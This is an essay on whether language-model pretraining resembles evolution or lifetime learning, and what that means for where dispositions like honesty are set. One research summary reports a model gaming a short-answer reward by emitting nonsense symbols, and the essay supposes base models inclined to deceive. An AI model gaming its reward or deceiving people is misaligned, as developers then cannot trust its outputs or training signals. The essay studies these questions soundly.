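# Is pretraining more like evolution or like lifetime learning? What the answer implies for choosing an AI model's starting biases

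## Evolution, lifetime learning and the stages of model training

A large language model, the type of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its behaviour from several stages of training. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant. Animals also get their behaviour from more than one process. Natural selection shaped their brains over many generations, and each brain then learns within one lifetime. AI researchers often compare training to these processes, but they disagree about whether pretraining is more like evolution or lifetime learning. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who wants an honest model needs to know which stage of training makes a model honest or dishonest, and how firmly.

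A zebra foal can walk 20 minutes after birth and run after an hour, according to the San Diego Zoo's *Zebra* page. Nobody teaches it to do either, but it does have to learn its mother's stripe pattern to stay near her. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also uses the zebra in his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A child takes years to learn to read, and *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) lists reading among the skills that depend on cues from other people. A language model that has just finished pretraining might tend to answer politely, or be ready to deceive someone when deception would serve a goal. Is that tendency more like the foal's running or the child's reading?

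### Selection as an outer loop

In natural selection, the members of a population carry slightly different genes, which guide the growth of their bodies and brains. The animals learn during their lives, and some leave more offspring than others. Genes that helped their carriers reproduce become more common, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes add new variation, and the cycle repeats. Learning affects which animals reproduce, since a foal that recognises its mother is more likely to survive. But the foal's genes do not record what it learned, so its own foals have to start over. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, treats this loss as a crippling flaw that a species escapes only when individuals can pass knowledge to their successors by some other route. Humans do this by talking and writing.

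Computer scientists would describe this as two nested loops. The outer loop is a slow search that adjusts how a faster learning process, the inner loop, starts or works. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes animals this way, with evolution as the outer loop and learning within a lifetime as the inner loop. In this account, evolution is a kind of reinforcement algorithm, with the number of offspring as its reward signal.

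The labels "inner" and "outer" are relative, which causes some of the trouble later. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm takes the pixels as input and chooses moves, while the outer algorithm, which is the learning algorithm, edits the inner one so that it plays better. If we add a further search for better learning algorithms, that search becomes the outer algorithm and the same learning algorithm becomes the inner one.

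Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a miniature with three loops. Each simulated animal was a network of 70 neurons, and its "lifetime" was 400 trials of a single task, such as judging whether two signals in a row were the same. Within a trial, the network had to hold the first signal in memory. Across trials, rewards changed its connections. Across generations, an evolutionary search adjusted the network's inborn settings. The strength of any one connection at time $t$ was

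$$W + \Pi \, P(t)$$

where $W$ is the strength at birth, $P(t)$ is the part that experience changes, and $\Pi$ is how much experience counts at that connection. Evolution could alter $W$ and $\Pi$. $P$ went back to zero at the start of every life, so no lessons carried over. With random $W$ and the same $\Pi$ everywhere, the networks learned very little. After 1,000 generations they could learn a task that Miconi had kept out of their evolution altogether.

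### Four things that selection can set

The most obvious starting bias is a brain's wiring at birth, the connections it has before experience changes them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) showed how much a starting pattern can do. They used a small "genome" network of about 2,000 parameters to generate roughly 600,000 connection strengths for a larger network that reads handwritten digits. The larger network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a randomly wired network and about 98% for a fully trained one. Unlike in nature, learning also shaped the "genome", because they repeatedly trained the larger network and fitted the small one to the result.

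Selection can also set the learning rule, which determines how connections change with experience. In Miconi's networks, $\Pi$ specifies this rule. A rule may favour some lessons over others. Biologists use the term "prepared learning" for an animal's evolved readiness to learn some associations faster than others. For example, someone who falls ill after dinner tends to develop an aversion to what they ate rather than to what they saw at the table.

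A reward function is the rule or circuit that scores outcomes as good or bad for a learner, as when sugar tastes pleasant and a burn hurts. Byrnes separates the reward function from the learning rule. In his account of the brain, one subsystem runs a general learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and picks actions likely to bring reward, and a different subsystem calculates the reward. Two animals with the same learning algorithm but different reward functions could therefore grow up wanting quite different things.

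Species also develop on different timetables. A giraffe calf normally stands within 30 minutes of birth, and National Geographic classes giraffes as precocial, meaning fairly self-sufficient from the start. Humans are altricial, born unable to move about and in need of intense care. Hernandez-Garcia also points to the long human childhood, spent almost entirely on learning, and to sensitive periods, when experience has an unusually large effect. Researchers have described or proposed such periods for vision and language.

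All four have rough counterparts in a language model: the starting weights, the procedure that updates them, the objective that scores the model's output, and the order of the training data. It is hard to assess a claim that "evolution did it" or "training did it" without knowing which of the four it concerns.

### How a language model is made

Developers first choose an architecture, the plan for how the model turns text into a prediction. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values, so the model at first produces gibberish.

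Pretraining then runs on an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.1 the loss is about 2.3, and if it was 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and takes a small step that way:

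$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. After training on trillions of tokens, the model has most of its knowledge and its general language ability, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is the model before post-training. A base model continues whatever text a user supplies. It will probably continue a courteous letter courteously, and it may well continue a swindler's sales pitch deceitfully, so it is awkward to ask whether the model is polite or deceitful without naming a role. The term "alignment prior" therefore means how likely a base model is to act in aligned or misaligned ways when it plays a given role. "Aligned" here means roughly in line with what the model's developers and users intend.

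Most developers now insert midtraining, a shorter stage of text prediction on selected data, between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) relays a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Midtraining for leading coding models now uses hundreds of billions of tokens, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

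Midtraining's boundaries are blurry too. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately put examples of instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining, and K2-Horizon's training starts using agentic data (records of a model carrying out tasks over many steps) at this stage instead of saving it for post-training. Researchers who trace a behaviour to "pretraining" therefore have to say what they count as pretraining.

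Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, preferences or rewards. Ettinger and colleagues do it in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Preference tuning shifts probability towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

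The stages use very different amounts of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for two open models. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion tokens in the same stages. Post-training accounts for less than 1% of the tokens in both models. The difference in time is smaller. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to reach the end of base training and about 9 more for post-training, although those 9 days include repeated runs with different settings. We can't tell from either measure which stage affects politeness more, since a little late data could in principle outweigh much more data from earlier stages.

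Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but the model still adapts to what is in its prompt. This is called in-context learning, and the adaptation is lost once the prompt is gone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in his 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that a model shown a list of houses with their floor areas and prices will continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. Karpathy, talking to Patel, compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the contents of the prompt to working memory.

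### Prior, inductive bias, disposition, innate

A prior is what a learner favours before it sees a particular set of data. Someone in Dublin who hears hooves behind them expects a horse before turning round. What counts as the prior depends on which data is meant. A base model is the result of pretraining, but it is the prior for post-training.

Inductive bias is anything in a learner that makes it prefer one generalisation to another when the data fit both. Zador's illustration is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, following the rule $2n$. But the rule

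$$2n + \tfrac{4}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

fits the same four numbers exactly and continues with 42. Nothing in the data rules it out, so a preference for 10 has to come from the learner. Hernandez-Garcia draws the general conclusion that learning without any inductive bias is impossible. Even a network with random weights has some, because its architecture makes certain patterns easier to pick up than others.

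Researchers use "disposition" to mean a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or fearfulness. A shopkeeper who gives correct change to a child, a drunk and a tax inspector has an honest disposition, while one who does so only for the inspector has learned a narrower behavior. A model that is polite in one style of test and rude elsewhere has likewise learned a narrow behavior rather than a polite disposition.

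A trait is innate if it is present, or reliably develops, without experience of the specific thing it concerns. For example, a rat that has never met a fox still avoids the smell of fox urine. Innate traits can appear late in development, as beards do. Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. Zador cites the brain's map of space, which appears when rat pups first explore outside the nest. This suggests an inborn capacity for mapping, but the map's contents depend on the place, and the brain forms a new map for a new place.

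Whether a disposition is innate or learned does not determine how hard it is to remove, in a model or an animal. Shuvaev and colleagues took starting weights suited to handwritten digits and trained the network to recognise clothing instead. It learned somewhat more slowly than a randomly wired network, as though it first had to unlearn the digits, but it did learn. Learned dispositions can also be hard to remove. Adults, for example, find it very hard to lose an accent.

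### Three ways to line up the stages

Whether anything in a language model is "innate" depends on what counts as the model's birth, and views on that differ. Karpathy treats pretraining as a rough, practical substitute for evolution. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a life to training, and an adult to the trained model. Patel leans the same way in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he credits evolution with good settings and loss functions for a learner whose parameters still need training within a life. Amodei places the stages of model training between the biological ones.

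| In biology | Pretraining as evolution (Karpathy) | Pretraining as lifetime learning (Byrnes) | In between (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining | Engineers writing the code | No exact match; pretraining and reinforcement learning fall between evolution and on-the-spot learning |
| What an animal has at birth | The base model | The code, before training runs | No exact match |
| Learning within a life | Post-training and in-context learning | Pretraining and all later training | No exact match; in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term learning |

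If pretraining is like evolution, a base model's politeness is like the foal's running. Dispositions would mostly be in place before post-training begins, and a developer who wanted different ones would look first at the pretraining data. If pretraining is like lifetime learning, politeness is more like reading. It would form during training, shaped by the data and the engineers' objective, and a late stage could matter as much as an early one. Under the in-between mapping, a developer can't know in advance which stage matters most. Readiness to deceive might settle at a different point from politeness, so the developer would have to test each disposition separately.

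## The view that pretraining does the work of evolution

Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution came out of a disagreement with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, about whether AI needs pretraining. Sutton had told Patel that an AI should learn from its own experience, as he thinks a squirrel does, without first imitating human text. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) replied that squirrels don't start from nothing.

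In his view, much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, and the rest adjusts abilities that already work well. A foal running for the first time has to solve a hard problem of vision and balance, and it would get nowhere by twitching its muscles at random to find out what worked. So evolution must have supplied most of the solution through the genes.

A neural network with random weights is like the twitching foal. Reinforcement learning improves a network only after it happens to earn a reward. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with twenty options at each step, and gives a reward only if all ten choices are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts ($20^{10}$), so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. An agent that already picks correctly half the time at each step succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often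 enough to start improving. Karpathy told Patel that he met this problem at OpenAI on a project called Universe, where he tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but the rewards were too rare. He now thinks the project came years too early, because developers need to build such agents on a language model.

Karpathy says that "pretraining is our crappy evolution." He claims that it plays the same role as evolution, since it brings a system to the point where reinforcement learning can take over. Nobody can rerun evolution, he reasons, but internet documents are plentiful, and a model that predicts them gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end of a long attempt. With the word "crappy," he concedes that animals hardly ever learn by being told the correct action, and that pretraining produces a mimic of human writers, which he calls a ghost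 and not an animal.

Hernandez-Garcia made a similar comparison in 2020, mainly about image classifiers. He described evolution as a pretrained model and suggested that training a network from scratch may be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. But using an adult makes the contrast easier to draw, because a baby has yet to learn most of what an adult knows. Hernandez-Garcia himself stresses how much data children take in.

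### Knowledge, or a way of finding it

Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge during its life, not the knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. He added that the genome is too small to list every connection in a brain.

Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back, and said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It stores knowledge, and it builds circuits (groups of weights that together carry out some operation) for solving problems and for in-context learning. The circuits are the part that resembles an evolved way of learning. Karpathy would gladly remove much of the stored knowledge. He wants a "cognitive core" that keeps the strategies for thinking and looks up most facts. He estimated that the leading models at the time had about a trillion parameters, and guessed that a billion might be enough for a cognitive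 core.

Karpathy thinks stored knowledge can hinder a model. While he was writing nanochat, a small chatbot program, in 2025, coding models kept trying to put back a standard component he had deliberately left out, apparently because most other people's code has it. He considers people's poor memory an advantage, since someone who can't recite a page has to look for the pattern in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from knowledge so cleanly. He thinks a version of himself with the same raw intelligence and far less knowledge would be rather dumb in practice. He also disputes Patel's premise, because he thinks evolution does pass on a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits.

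Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, ran an experiment that bears on this premise. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent, scored it, and used the best performers to produce the next generation. Offspring inherited a parent's weights from before training, plus some random noise, so they did not inherit what the parent had learned. One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks lasted about 5 steps before training, no better than the 7 or so of untrained networks that had not evolved. On another task, matching plants and animals to their attributes, the evolved networks also performed poorly before training. But after 4,000 generations they needed only 148 rounds of training to reach the target, compared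 with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

This looks like Patel's description, in which selection produces quick learners that know nothing useful yet. However, when Midler and Pan Vazquez selected networks for performance alone, with no learning in between, they got perfect pole balancers. So selection can build in skill or a readiness to acquire it, depending on how the networks are scored. The quick learners had evolved on the same task they then learned, so they are weaker evidence of a general way to learn than Miconi's networks, which mastered a task he had kept out of their evolution.

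Pretraining arguably scores both what a model already knows and how well it adapts. When a model predicts the first words of a document, it can rely only on its weights. By the ten-thousandth word, it can also adapt to the preceding text, and the loss counts those predictions too. We should expect such an objective to produce circuits for adapting, which supports Karpathy's view, though he doesn't make this argument himself. The argument doesn't fully answer Patel's objection, because a base model also holds an enormous number of specific facts, such as the capital of Peru, that no newborn animal knows.

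### Evolution in place of learning

Karpathy's comparison is loose and practical. In their June 2026 essay *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro mean theirs more literally, and would stop calling language model training "learning".

Their main subject is an argument about how children learn language. Dutch speakers can shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*, but they can't shorten *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is") in the same way, and no parent teaches them the difference. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that children hear too little speech to work out the rules of their language (the "poverty of the stimulus"), so they must have an innate Universal Grammar. Language models seemed to weaken this argument because they start with no grammar and end up writing grammatical prose. In an informal test by van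 Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, Google's Gemini told the two Dutch sentences apart. Some scholars, including Steven Piantadosi, concluded that children could also learn language without an innate grammar.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that these scholars have compared the child with the wrong process. They distinguish three processes: maturation, in which an inborn faculty unfolds once a child hears speech; learning, which depends entirely on outside exposure; and evolution, in which an environment selects among blind variations over generations. If training is evolution, a trained model corresponds to what a newborn already has, so it can't be used to determine whether the newborn then learns its language or matures into it. The models avoid the poverty of the stimulus because they see trillions of words, while a child hears a tiny fraction of that.

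The philosopher Daniel Dennett ranks creatures by how they come to behave as they do. Darwinian creatures, such as a spider spinning its web, have fixed behaviour shaped by selection. Skinnerian creatures change their behaviour during their lives in response to reward or harm. Popperian creatures can try an action in imagination first. Gregorian creatures, of which humans are the best example, also adopt tools for thinking from one another, above all language. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use this ranking to classify language models and put them in the lowest rank, Darwinian, although Gregorian creatures produced the text that shapes them.

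They then compare the possible settings of the weights to a population, each gradient step to a small mutation, the text to the environment, and prediction error to the pressure to survive. They liken post-training on human ratings, which acts as a further filter, to sexual selection. To illustrate the timescale, they cite a ChatGPT estimate that a person would have to read continuously for about 2,855 years to get through the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

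Some of this comparison is stretched. A training run has only one model, with no rivals that die. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also write that a model goes through more generations of selection than the whole history of life on Earth, which can't be right. If each gradient step averages over four million tokens, the smaller Olmo 3 model's 5.93 trillion training tokens amount to about 1.5 million steps. Bacteria that divide once a day go through about a trillion generations in three billion years.

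Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's treatment of the architecture is harder to reconcile with this view. They call it a "digital genome" because the layers, the way the model relates words to one another and the choice of objective all limit what the model can come to represent, much as Universal Grammar is supposed to limit the languages a child can acquire. But evolution changes genomes, while gradient descent doesn't change the architecture. If the architecture is the genome, pretraining looks like something that happens to one individual with that genome, which is close to Byrnes's view. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro could answer that the trained weights are a second, more specific inheritance. They do expect a trained model to contain something like Universal Grammar.

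They propose testing that expectation by checking whether a trained model learns an unfamiliar human language from relatively little text and struggles, as people do, with an artificial language designed to break the rules that human languages share. A positive result might not show that pretraining is more like evolution than lifetime learning. As Hernandez-Garcia points out, a Spanish speaker can use much of what they know when learning Italian and very little when learning Mandarin, even though Spanish itself is learned.

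### Selection without an error signal

Natural selection is less precise than gradient descent, which computes a separate correction for every weight. Selection depends on whether an organism leaves offspring, so a helpful mutation can disappear because its carrier also had a harmful one. Mathematically, though, this difference weakens the comparison less than one might expect.

Evolution strategies are a simple artificial form of selection. An engineer takes a network with weights $\theta$, makes $N$ copies, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ of scale $\sigma$ to each copy, and scores each with a reward $R$. The weights then move towards the noise that scored well:

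$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\theta + \sigma \varepsilon_n)\, \varepsilon_n$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Nobody computes a gradient here. But when $\sigma$ is small,

$$R(\theta + \sigma \varepsilon) \approx R(\theta) + \sigma\, \varepsilon \cdot \nabla R(\theta)$$

If we multiply this by $\varepsilon$ and average over many draws, the first term disappears, because the noise averages to zero, and the second leaves $\sigma \nabla R(\theta)$, so the average step is a gradient step. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a related result for training in which random mutations of the weights pass or fail a test. When the mutations are small, this training is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, and its average over many runs is equivalent to plain gradient descent.

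The result depends on small changes that build on one another. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) examines the alternative of drawing whole networks at random and keeping the first that fits the data. It proves, for a simple class of models, that networks found this way generalise worse as they get wider and better as they get deeper.

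In the tests by Midler and Pan Vazquez, plain selection and gradient descent gave similar results. Both reached the maximum score on pole balancing, and both learned the broad categories of plants and animals before the narrow ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found larger differences in language models, using only 30 noisy copies per step on models with up to 8 billion weights. On an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 31% to 67% correct, while the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods reached 55%. They then rewarded a model for short answers. Under the standard method, it sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Under evolution strategies it never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu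 and colleagues suspect that a cheat that needs precise weights fails in most of the noisy copies, so it never scores well on average.

If that explanation holds up, the method of search can affect a disposition even when the starting model and the reward stay the same. Later results are mixed. Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times further than standard reinforcement learning did, and that the model got steadily worse at the one existing skill they tracked. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether the movement causes the forgetting, since large changes across a whole model can leave most of its behavior the same. All these language model experiments began with a pretrained model, so they don't show what selection would produce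 from random weights.

Two networks can also behave identically but differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. One evolved in Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images by picking the ones they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the image. The evolved network had a fairly clean internal organisation, while the trained one had split single ideas into pieces and tangled the pieces with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself. The people using Picbreeder had no fixed goal, and an evolutionary search for one particular image would probably produce a tangle as well. The difficulty for Karpathy's comparison is therefore that pretraining has a single fixed objective, while the demands on an animal keep changing with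 its surroundings and its rivals.

So the missing error signal seems a fairly weak reason to reject the comparison. A more important difference, as most critics would probably agree, is that selection changes genes, which then have to grow a brain, while gradient descent changes the network directly.

### Instincts from text

This view implies that choosing the pretraining data would amount to choosing a model's instincts, though the people who hold it don't draw that inference. Karpathy's argument is about competence. When Patel asked him which parts of human intelligence AI had most failed to replicate, his answer included the amygdala, a brain region he associates with emotions and instincts. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro go further and deny that language models have any goals or survival instincts. They think this is why a model can be helpful in one context and useless in the next.

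But the inference doesn't require the model to have goals. A spider can have an instinct to build webs without having a purpose. Similarly, a model may readily continue a swindler's pitch, and developers care about that tendency whatever causes it. A developer who took the inference seriously would screen and supplement the text before pretraining, then test the base model in many roles before turning it into an assistant.

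Karpathy's experience gives only partial support to the idea that post-training works mostly with what pretraining has already put in the model. He told Patel that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, had greatly surprised him because a little fine-tuning on conversations quickly changed a base model's manner while preserving its knowledge from pretraining. Honesty might persist as the knowledge did or change as easily as the manner, and experiments on persistence are needed to find out which.

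It is also unclear whether honesty belongs with the knowledge or the problem-solving circuits in his division. If a model's readiness to deceive comes from remembered examples of confidence tricks, removing those memories might weaken it. But the model may instead have learned deception as a general strategy for getting things done, in which case that strategy would remain in the cognitive core.

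## The view that pretraining is lifetime learning

Byrnes compares evolution to engineers choosing the architecture, the objective and settings such as the step size, rather than to any part of a training run. Every later change to the weights counts as learning within the model's lifetime. Patel takes much the same view. On both versions, a base model has already done most of its learning, so it isn't comparable to a newborn.

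Byrnes wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* in 2021, mainly to predict how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn and do whatever a person can. He pointed out that people, not automated searches, had designed every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this is because automated search is good at producing things that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as an image classifier that recognises trucks of every shape and colour. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, though they take a lot of compute to run. So he expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and the AI to acquire its knowledge through training.

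In an update, Byrnes conceded that a trained GPT-3 is in some sense a learning algorithm found by an automated search. This matters because Karpathy's case depends on circuits for in-context learning. But Byrnes doubts that training will produce a really good learner this way. A system that is given a biology textbook and then a quiz can pass because it learned from the book or because it already knew biology, and the more it already knows, the less training rewards learning. He argues that evolution avoided this problem because a genome has too little room for knowledge, so humans had to learn about the world to understand it.

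### Which parts of the brain learn

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. He means that these parts start out like a network with random weights, sending signals no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. The zebra foal's first steps would have to come mostly from circuits like this.

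On Byrnes's hypothesis, the brain is not a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. Some behaviour that we would call innate could even be learned by the learning parts of the brain. In his hypothetical example, a young bird can judge from birth what a good song sounds like but has to learn how to sing one by trial and error.

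Part of Byrnes's evidence is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, even though it handles vision, hearing, language and planning. If all of it runs roughly the same algorithm, the differences between regions must come largely from the signals each one receives, and so from learning. Zador also notes that the visual and auditory cortex are wired similarly. Byrnes admits that opinions differ on this, and he isn't sure whether other neuroscientists would consider his overall hypothesis mainstream.

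A language model's code contains no ready-made reflexes like those an animal's brainstem provides, so if training is the model's lifetime, its innate part is smaller than any animal's.

### How much fits in a genome

The most common argument for this view is that the genome is too small to be a pretrained model. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most

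$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ megabytes}$$

Patel gives the figure as 3 gigabytes, which is the size of a file that uses a whole byte for each letter. He adds that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins.

Zador calculated how much space a complete list of the brain's connections would need, assuming $10^{11}$ neurons with a thousand connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections. Identifying each connection's target neuron takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so the list would need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, or 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of it described the brain. A very small animal's genome does have enough room. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which ones connect needs about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues put its genome at about 200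 million bits, roughly two thousand times the size of the table.

Patel guesses that a leading language model has about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times the size of the human genome. So a baby can't inherit anything like the weights a developer has at the end of pretraining.

However, the number of connections in a brain does not measure how much it knows. Byrnes originally compared the genome with the 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) of the cortex, then added a correction after a reader objected. A perfectly regular grid of 100 trillion synapses would store no information, because one short rule describes it. He still thinks that people learn almost everything they know during their lives, even on very conservative assumptions about how much a synapse stores.

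One version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote fairly fluent English with 774 million weights. At one byte per weight, it would just about fit into the 775 megabytes of a human genome. The genome's capacity alone therefore can't rule out an inherited grammar. This doesn't show that babies inherit one, because only part of the genome concerns the brain, and natural selection can't edit DNA nearly as precisely as gradient descent adjusts weights.

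*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a LessWrong post about ChatGPT, originally made the opposite comparison, treating training as evolution and the weights as DNA. In that comparison, ChatGPT knows about Lincoln only in the way a child knows to pull its hand back from a hot oven. The post's author later withdrew most of this, partly because a commenter argued from the size of the genome that about 99.9% of what people know comes from their own experience. But the author reasonably replied that nobody has much intuition for what ten megabytes of well-written code could specify. The commenter had estimated that the code for a language model's architecture takes only kilobytes. If the genome is code, it is a far longer program than any that engineers write for a language model, with much more room for specific instincts.

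### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". He proposes that the genome holds rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. *The Genomic Code* (2024) similarly proposes that evolution has compressed a model of the organism into the genome, and that each embryo unpacks it.

Shuvaev and colleagues used their small "genome" network to test how much behaviour such rules can encode. They gave every neuron in the large network a short binary label, representing the molecular tags on the surface of a real cell. The small network took the labels of two neurons as input and returned the strength of the connection between them. It had too few parameters to memorise each connection, so it had to find regularities in them. For the digits, they repeated the cycle of training the large network and refitting the small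 one 500 times.

| Task | Compression | Score before any learning | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | Close to the trained level | About twice the untrained level |

A network with random weights is about 10% accurate on both the digits and the photographs. In BeamRider, the score before learning stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated connections in the digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, so the arrangement of the connections mattered.

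The researchers were surprised to find that the inherited wiring gave the photograph network a higher starting score than a random network but the same learning curve afterward. By contrast, the networks that Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved started with no useful skill but learned quickly.

Transfer to new tasks was mixed. Wiring for digits had slowed learning to recognise clothing, but wiring for photographs helped a great deal with learning to read house numbers. Copying every weight from the trained photograph network cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and a network grown from the genome did just as well with 92 times fewer inherited numbers. When only the first layer came from the genome, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than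 starting from random weights, probably because those layers had specialised in aeroplanes and cats.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested something closer to a disposition, which was how a simulated cheetah moves when it is rewarded for going forward quickly. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble along on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned the reward without proper running. Networks grown from a genome, at only 4.9-fold compression, ran normally from the first attempt. When the experimenters increased gravity by 50%, the grown networks also adapted much faster than direct copies, which first had to unlearn their tricks. The experiment covered one simulated task with a handful of training runs, so the result may not hold elsewhere. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a general reason to expect it, since a pattern that survives heavy compression probably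 reflects the task and not a quirk of training.

If so, a base model differs from a genome in an important way, because post-training starts from all of the base model's weights, including their quirks, whereas a baby starts with only what fits in its genome. Zador makes the same contrast between brains and networks that reuse another network's weights.

The experiments fall well short of the several hundred thousand-fold compression a human brain would need. But the method should become more efficient as networks grow, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, and 37 digits would be enough for every neuron in a human brain. Later work also supports the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a version with some randomness in the connections does better at high compression, and in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026),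 a small generating network matched direct training on two further tasks.

A small genome therefore rules out inheriting the finished wiring of a whole cortex or a large stock of facts, but not skills. Dispositions may need even less space than skills. Once the rest of the brain is in place, choosing one temperament from a million possible ones takes only 20 bits. The capacity argument is therefore strong for the kind of knowledge that fills a base model, but weak for dispositions such as timidity or honesty.

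Zador himself uses the bottleneck to argue that most animal behaviour is innate. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for how engineers train networks, because training has to provide what animals get from both evolution and lifetime learning.

### The gap in data

An obvious objection to treating pretraining as a lifetime is that no person takes in so much text. Patel estimates that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood at 10 trillion tokens, and 500,000 times as much at 100 trillion. Supporters of the evolution view can easily explain the difference, because on their view pretraining has to make up for the billions of years of selection that a child benefits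 from at birth.

Patel's first answer is the size of the genome. His second is that models still need far too much data after they have supposedly caught up. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, he says, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens.

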